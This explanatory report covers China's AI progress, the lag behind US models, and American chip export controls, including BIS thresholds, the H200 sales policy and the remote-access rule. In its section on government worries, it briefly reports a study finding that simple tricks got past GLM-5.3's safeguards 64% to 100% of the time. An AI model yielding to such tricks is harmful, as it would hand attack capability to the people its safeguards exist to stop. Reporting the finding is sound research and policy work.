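# Policy responses to China's AI progress: export controls, open-weight restrictions, investment and standards

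## China's AI progress and why it worries other governments

China is the only country besides the United States whose companies build AI models close to the best in the world. The American government and, to differing degrees, several of its allies treat that progress as both a security problem and an economic one. Since October 2022, Washington has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China. People disagree much more about whether those limits are a good idea and what else to do. Some want to tighten the limits, while others want to sell China more chips. Some would restrict the Chinese models that anyone can download, while others would rather fund American competitors or agree on rules with Beijing.

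### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Building one requires tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed to train and run AI models. It also requires electricity to run the chips, a vast amount of text, code and other data, and skilled researchers. China has plenty of electricity and researchers but is short of chips. The best chips are American designs, especially Nvidia's, and the United States has far more total compute, which is the amount of calculation available to train or run models.

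Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The largest models have trillions of them. Chips process the training data in batches and adjust the weights after each one, so that the model predicts the data a little better. In later stages, the model attempts problems, and the training program shifts the weights toward whatever worked. Running the trained model also takes compute for every request. One short answer takes very little, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs a great many chips, and so do agents, which are models that work on long tasks by themselves. A country short of chips may end up with weaker models, or with good ones that it can't offer to many people.

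A model trained with less compute is not always much worse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times higher, though Epoch marks it as speculative. On Epoch's overall index of ability, Kimi scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the usual pattern, in which a follower reaches roughly the same ability some months later with much less compute.

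If a developer keeps a trained model's weights on its own or a partner's servers, the model is closed. Customers use it over a network, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer can't take it back. Open source is a stricter term that also requires sharing the training data and code (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe.

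In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. American officials allege that Chinese developers have distilled closed American models without permission.

### Where Chinese AI stands at the end of 2026

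The strongest Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights and comes from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it came fourth overall on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its big gains were in long practical tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it solved 67% of tasks, compared with 13% for Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3. It is weaker in science. On a scientific version of the same test, Moonshot reported a score of 38.1 for its model and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

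Moonshot is followed by Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek with its V4 family, Alibaba with Qwen, and the phone maker Xiaomi with MiMo. Most of their well-known models are open-weight, but some, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only through a service. Developers can also delay releasing the weights, as Moonshot did when it sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing them.

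These models' reputation for being cheap is partly deserved. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens sent to it and $10 per million it writes, half the rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). But some models use many more tokens than others to finish a task. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, only slightly below the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found a smaller cost advantage for DeepSeek. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than the small American model closest to it in ability and price, depending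 on the test.

Chinese AI models have gained users abroad, including many American companies, because they are cheap and their weights are free to download, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Reliable counts of these users are scarce because a company that downloads a model doesn't have to tell anyone.

### How far behind

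The United States and China are usually compared by lag, the time between an American model first reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Most published estimates instead measure the lag between closed and open-weight models. This currently gives nearly the same result, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag between open-weight and closed models at 93 days on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases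 a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China is ahead in open models.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average since January 2026 at four months on overall ability and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

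CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The S-shaped curve σ equals one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then finds the first American model to have reached the Chinese model's ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

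The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looks about two months behind. On one of the mathematics contests in CAISI's set, it scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than to a private one. That is a reason to trust the longer estimates more, although the private tests also lean toward particular skills.

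The lag in any one field can also change quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported in July that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This is consistent with AISI's July estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

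All these figures measure the lag from an American model's public release, but American labs have stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka also notes. The lag is longer when measured from the day a lab first had the ability in-house, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described some American labs slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead, so the gap between unreleased and released models is probably larger at American labs.

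### What governments are afraid of

"Chinese AI" covers several worries, and a government that acts on one of them may do nothing for the others.

One concern is that armed forces can use capable models to sift intelligence, plan operations, guide drones and break into networks. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List for helping to modernize China's military. American firms need a license to send controlled goods to the foreign organizations on this list. If the People's Liberation Army runs a model on its own servers, American rules about downloads won't stop it. But American rules can restrict the supply of chips, which is why people who fear military use most tend to favor export controls.

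Cyberattacks raise a different worry, because anyone could carry them out. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Three months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Chip controls come too late for a model already on the internet, so the more relevant responses are limits on releasing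 or using such weights and faster repair of vulnerable software. The same worry would apply equally to an American open-weight model with the same skills.

The risks of economic dependence develop more slowly. A company that builds its products on a cheap Chinese model can keep using the weights it has, but it needs the next version to keep up. By then the developer may have changed the price or the license, or Beijing may have restricted exports. A ban would leave the company without a comparable model at the same price. This is the argument for public funding and for good American open models. Others who share the same fear would sell chips to China so that China becomes the dependent one.

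Other governments also worry about censorship and surveillance. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply may leave out the same information when it answers users in other countries. The US government has asked CAISI, a center within the standards agency NIST, to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, according to NIST. The risk of surveillance depends more on where the model runs. The Chinese authorities can get access to requests sent to a service in China, but a company that runs the same weights on its own machines need not send the developer anything. Testing, purchasing rules and technical standards suit these problems better than chip controls do. Surveillance of people inside China is harder to affect from outside, and the tools for that are the Entity List and rules on what buyers may use a chip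 for.

The last worry is that a short lead over China leaves the United States less time for safety. A lab with a long lead can spend months testing a model or hold it back. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that similarly capable models had arrived. If the lead is three months, a two-month delay for safety uses up most of it. The United States could try to lengthen its lead by denying China chips, or it could agree with China that both sides will take the time. But tightening chip controls gives China less reason to cooperate.

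### Doubts about the race

Some doubters think the threat is overstated. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls "China will assuredly catch us in AI" a simple story that gets attention because it is simple. On this view, the long run depends more on economics than on ability, because closed labs earn more and their revenue pays for the next round of investment. The lag figures give the doubters some support. Epoch's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figures for major releases since 2024 show no clear trend. China is keeping pace but not catching up. Still, a steady lag behind a fast-moving frontier means that the models anyone can download keep getting more powerful, and the risk of cyberattack depends on that power rather than on the size of the lag.

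Others object to the word "race". Nobody has shown that there is a finish line, or that being three months ahead at that point would decide anything. The word may also encourage countries to race. If American officials believe that second place means defeat, they will cut off chips and tell their labs to hurry. Chinese officials will see an attempt to hold their country down and hurry as well, and each side can then cite the other's actions as proof of a race. This objection is strongest against the fear of losing the safety margin, which exists only because labs feel chased. It is much weaker against the fear of cyberattack, since a hospital with unpatched software is in danger whichever country is ahead. AISI also has a use for the lag that doesn't depend on there being a race, as advance notice of when today's closed abilities will be available without safeguards.

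The main remedies line up with the worries roughly as follows.

| Remedy | What supporters want it to achieve | Main worry behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Keep China's military and its AI labs short of compute | Military use; lost safety margin |
| Sell China some chips, but not the best | Keep Chinese developers reliant on American hardware and fund American research | Economic dependence |
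| Restrict open-weight models | Stop dangerous abilities from spreading beyond recall and keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems | Cyberattack; censorship and surveillance |
| Invest at home, including in American open models | Give companies and other countries a good alternative at a similar price | Economic dependence |
| Set standards and make agreements with China | Create common tests and let both sides take time over safety | Lost safety margin; cyberattack |

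## How American export controls on AI chips work

The United States has used chip controls longer than any of the other policy responses covered here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS usually requires an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or to a foreign user, rather than banning a sale outright. It also decides how readily to grant licenses, so it can tighten or loosen the controls by changing which chips need a license or how it judges applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to give notice and take comments before a rule takes effect, so companies may suddenly need a license for a chip they could previously sell freely.

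### From chip to license

An exporter first checks whether American rules apply to the chip. The rules cover all chips located or made in the United States and many made elsewhere. The exporter then looks up the chip's code on the Commerce Control List. The most powerful AI chips fall under code 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. An ordinary laptop processor has a less restrictive code and can be exported to almost any country.

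Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Macau is not in the group, so the rules list it separately. Exporting a chip with code 3A090 to any of these places requires a license. A license is also required if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, even if the buyer operates in Singapore or Dubai. Below, "Chinese-headquartered" describes a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is.

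Two further checks cover who the buyer is and what it plans to do with the chips. The buyer may be on the Entity List or belong to a foreign military. An end-use control, which is a rule based partly on how an item will be used, may also apply. Exporters can't avoid these checks by not asking questions, because the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

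If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the application with no presumption either way. They can still refuse it or attach conditions, so a change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review makes sales possible but does not guarantee any.

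### Measuring a chip

BIS decides whether a chip belongs under 3A090 mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. So in practice, TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

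Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chipmaker from changing a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way. When formats give different results, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that data sheets often advertise, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

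If the rule limited only TPP, a company could get around it by selling several small chips, each under the limit, for the buyer to wire together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A small chip made with an advanced process has a high density even if its TPP is modest.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* set the thresholds in October 2023. A data-center chip falls in the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is in this class if its silicon area is about 270 square millimeters or less. A second class, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips. A chip falls in this class if its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or if its TPP is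 at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Here is how three Nvidia chips come out, using Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers:

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Approximate performance density | 2.9 | 19 | 22 |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
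| Sale to a buyer in China | Below both classes, but BIS began requiring a license by letter in April 2025 | License needed; case-by-case review if the seller meets the January 2026 conditions | License needed; presumption of denial |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS published the thresholds, and got as close to them as it could. The chip's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2.

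### Chips from foreign factories

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The American government applies its export controls to chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and most designers use American software. BIS can therefore require a license for an AI chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes, even if the chip never enters the United States.

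BIS has widened the reach of the foreign direct product rule several times. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added new versions of the rule, largely for chipmaking equipment. The same package gave high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, its own control code, 3A090.c. A buyer who obtained the processor without HBM would still struggle to keep it supplied with data.

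However, a factory can't always tell what a chip is for. A customer may send TSMC or Samsung a design, describe it as something harmless and pass the finished chips on to a company in China. To address this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. According to an April notice from BIS (2026), they could do so in three ways, which involved designers that BIS had approved, designers that qualified as "authorized" under set criteria, and approved packaging companies. A packager could vouch, for instance, that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H200's processor.

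### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule, the first to restrict sales of AI chips to China as a class, combined a performance limit of 4,800 with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia complied by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 they were based on. A year later BIS dropped the limit on link speed and added one on performance density, changes that brought both chips under the controls. It also began requiring licenses for exports to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then released the H20 to comply with the revised rule.

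In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with one worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country. A small group of close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would have faced caps. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H200-class chips. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but the old text remained in the regulations for a year and a half.

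Meanwhile, US policy on the H20 changed twice in four months. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, and in April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. BIS based the requirement on the chip's memory bandwidth and link speed, since its TPP was within the existing limit. There was a technical case for this, because the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer requests with a trained model. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

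In September 2025, BIS issued its last big rule of the year, the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any firm that listed companies own by half or more. Until then, the list had applied only to the organizations named on it, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Washington paused the rule after about six weeks as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the pause to end on November 9, 2026.

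BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause on the Affiliates Rule beyond that date, to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that this gives the truce another two months. Beijing matched the extension by suspending its own export controls on 16 American entities for the same period, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The pause matters less for AI chips, because any Chinese-headquartered buyer needs a license anyway, but it does affect who can qualify for the easier review that BIS introduced in January 2026.

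### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the export side of this policy into effect on January 15. It removed the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900 based on its published speed. All Blackwell data-center chips in the B200's class are well over both limits.

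To get case-by-case review, the seller must certify that it meets a long list of conditions, the most important of which concern supply. Sales to China must not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for domestic use.

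That cap is looser than it sounds, because BIS counts all American sales since the chip's launch. If a company has sold a million units of a chip to American users over two years, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, even if American demand has since moved to a newer product. An older chip can therefore have a large allowance when few Americans still want it, while a chip designed for China would have almost none.

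Other conditions concern the customer. No military or intelligence user, and no one on the Entity List, may buy the chips or use them remotely. While the Affiliates Rule is on hold, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company could in principle still qualify. The buyer must screen its own customers and describe its physical security. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places. A company that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to users the application did not name.

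An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must then test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the application. The tests must take place in the United States, and the easier review covers only exports from there, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. Shipments to China from other countries, such as Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial.

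BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year. The testing lab can check the hardware quite reliably, but officials in Washington have a much harder time checking who uses a data center in China a year after the chips arrive. For that, the rule depends mostly on promises from buyers and sellers.

Oddly, the rule allows case-by-case review when a supplier wants to sell H200s to a Chinese company for a data center in China, but keeps the presumption of denial when the same company wants them for its data center in Malaysia.

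### Chinese companies outside China

For about a year, many people in the industry were unsure whether that second sale needed a license. The requirement began on November 17, 2023, but when BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left unclear whether it would still enforce older requirements that the rule had absorbed. Some sellers could read the announcement as permission. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described this as an opening that the Commerce Department itself had created, and reported that it was unclear how many chips had been sold this way.

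On May 31, 2026, BIS closed the opening with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirmed that advanced chips need a license to go to any Chinese-headquartered company, wherever it is located. Legally, this was only a clarification, because the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explained.

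BIS let "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing already delivered chips "until further notice". The guidance did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026), so operators could not be certain they qualified.

Even after this, a Chinese company had a legal way to use chips that it could not buy. It could rent them.

### Renting instead of buying

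Export law developed to regulate things that cross borders, but when a company in Shanghai rents time on a server in Johor, Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia. The customer sends in data and code and gets back results, which may include a trained model's weights. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Blackwell chips that no one could legally have sold to it. Remote access became more valuable as the limits on buying chips tightened.

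On November 19, 2026, BIS closed much of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

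The press release and the rule both refer to "super intelligence" chips, using the Trump administration's term for AI. The president ordered agencies to use the term, and a footnote in the rule explains the substitution. The rule covers the same codes as before, 3A090 and 4A090, apart from separately sold HBM, and does not depend on whether a model is smarter than people.

#### The license for data centers

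BIS wrote an end-use control rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports a covered chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to a "significant" amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS will judge applications case by case.

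The control also applies to chips that were installed long ago. BIS's regulations treat a change in how someone uses an item inside a foreign country as a kind of transfer. If a data center in Thailand bought its chips to serve local banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a license to do so, even if it had no part in the original export. Putting American chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the license requirement, because the rule sets no minimum share of American content.

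Operators that were already renting out this much compute to Chinese-headquartered companies when the rule appeared must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to cut off their supply of new chips, which matters much more to a data center that replaces its hardware every few years than to one about to close. BIS's procedures allow it up to 90 days to decide on an application, so an operator that spends a month preparing one may not have an answer by the deadline.

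The control has one large exception, for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so an inspector would need to see what a customer is running to know whether the exception applies.

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, which already required a license to ship advanced chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve one Chinese tenant, some earlier shipments may have been illegal. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. Operators have an obvious defense in the older advice on cloud computing.

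#### The five added countries

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement and its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Licensing by destination mostly went back to the country groups used in 2023, with the addition of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says that chips sent to these five countries carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to buyers or countries that aren't allowed to have them.

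Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the buyer is, with an exclusion for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. An American cloud company can keep supplying its data center in Singapore without a license for the destination, provided that the exporter reports the shipment, but a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The exclusion doesn't cover the data-center control, so the American company still needs a license if it rents out more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

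BIS can add more countries to the list. It has also warned that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. This pressures Malaysian and Thai officials to police data centers for the United States.

#### The tighter foundry rules

Advanced chips are presumed to be restricted, and the rule also leaves factories and packagers fewer ways to overcome that presumption without BIS's involvement. The change affects designers in places where AI chips require a license, which now include the five added countries, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer.

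이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported for South Korea's *Electronic Times* that Washington had sharply narrowed the approved-packager route to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. South Korean companies are worried because Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips for designers in other countries, and the local packaging companies that finish those chips had both used the route as a fast track. A legitimate startup in Singapore with a new design will now probably wait longer for its chips too.

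#### How much compute the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips a Chinese company can still rent without a license. The limit is about 760 H200s, or fewer than a hundred standard eight-chip servers. For the B200 it is 333 chips, or between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. The same amount of compute would take almost 5,070 H20s, but the H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds and so appears not to count.

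That is small by the standards of frontier AI but still useful. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of this peak, a fairly typical share, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would take these chips a little over seven months. Training at 8-bit precision could cut that to perhaps four. A Chinese developer could therefore stay under the threshold and still train a good model, but training would be slow and leave little compute for experiments.

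The threshold applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked" ones that share their work as a single system. Splitting a training run across several unlinked sites would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each request needs only a few chips. Under the rule as written, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators and serve its customers from all of them. BIS says it wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, so it may have to revisit the threshold. Morrison Foerster is advising companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites.

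## The case for denying China advanced chips

People who want to deny China advanced chips think BIS now allows too much. Some would settle for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell generation out of the country. Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, would end all AI chip exports to China. He thinks no policy can allow sales, be enforceable and still protect national security (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

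Supporters of denying China advanced chips include members of Congress from both parties, security analysts and some AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling the chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, and Nvidia earns money by selling them.

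### The argument

Put together from its supporters' various statements, the argument runs like this:

1. A country's compute limits how good its AI models can be and how many people can use them.
2. A few companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them.
3. China can't soon make enough comparable chips of its own.
4. Even a lead of months could matter a great deal, because AI may speed up AI research or decide military contests.
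5. It is better for the United States and its allies to hold that lead than for China to, and worth what it costs to keep.

So they should refuse to sell. Evidence can settle the claims about compute, suppliers and Chinese production. The claim about the lead is an empirical forecast, and the preference for an American lead is a value judgment.

Supporters often quote Chinese developers to back the claim about compute. At a conference in Beijing in January, Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, said that American compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or ten to a hundred times as large, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Khawam adds that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the compute shortage. Developers who want more chips have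 a reason to complain of a shortage, but it is also awkward to admit one in front of investors.

Supporters of denying China the chips can accept that Chinese labs have trained good models with little compute, because training one model is only a small part of what the chips are for. Khawam estimates that the January rule's cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. Working together at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could repeat GPT-5's training run in about two days, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the run's size. A country needs that many chips for the thousands of experiments that labs use to decide what to train, and for serving the finished model.

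The claim about suppliers is the least disputed. American companies design the chips, TSMC makes most of them, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the machines used to make them. Few important technologies depend on so few firms, which is why supporters think denial could work for chips when it would be hopeless for software. But this dependence also means the policy fails if the Netherlands or Japan won't cooperate.

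McGuire estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it could make more. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls China's lack of advanced chips, and its inability to make them at scale, the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States.

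FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the controls, says that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This roughly fits Khawam's figures, which imply that Chinese factories should produce around 450,000 chips in 2026, about half the 900,000 allowed under the cap. If output then doubled every year, their total output since the start of 2026 would pass three million near the end of 2028. But three million is more than three times the cap, so FDD Action's scenario is not the policy that BIS adopted. Even the capped amount is alarming to supporters of the controls, since it would triple the compute that China could add in 2026 from its own factories.

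### Why months might matter

The best-known argument that a lead of a few months could matter comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that very powerful AI would take millions of chips, that export controls could stop China from getting them, and that a temporary lead could become lasting because AI systems can help build better ones.

A fixed lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability if AI progress speeds up. Suppose that AI ability, however one measures it, doubles every *d* months. A country that is *L* months behind then has 2^(−L/d) of the leader's ability. With a lag of four months and a doubling every year, the follower has about 79% of the leader's ability. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every two months, the same lag leaves the follower with 25%. Chips would also matter more in such a world, because if models do the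 research, a country's supply of researchers depends on how many chips it has to run them on.

The arithmetic assumes that the lag stays the same, but the lag might change. A follower can read the leader's papers, distill the leader's models and use its own models to speed up research. A follower with far fewer chips would benefit less from these methods, but nobody knows how much less.

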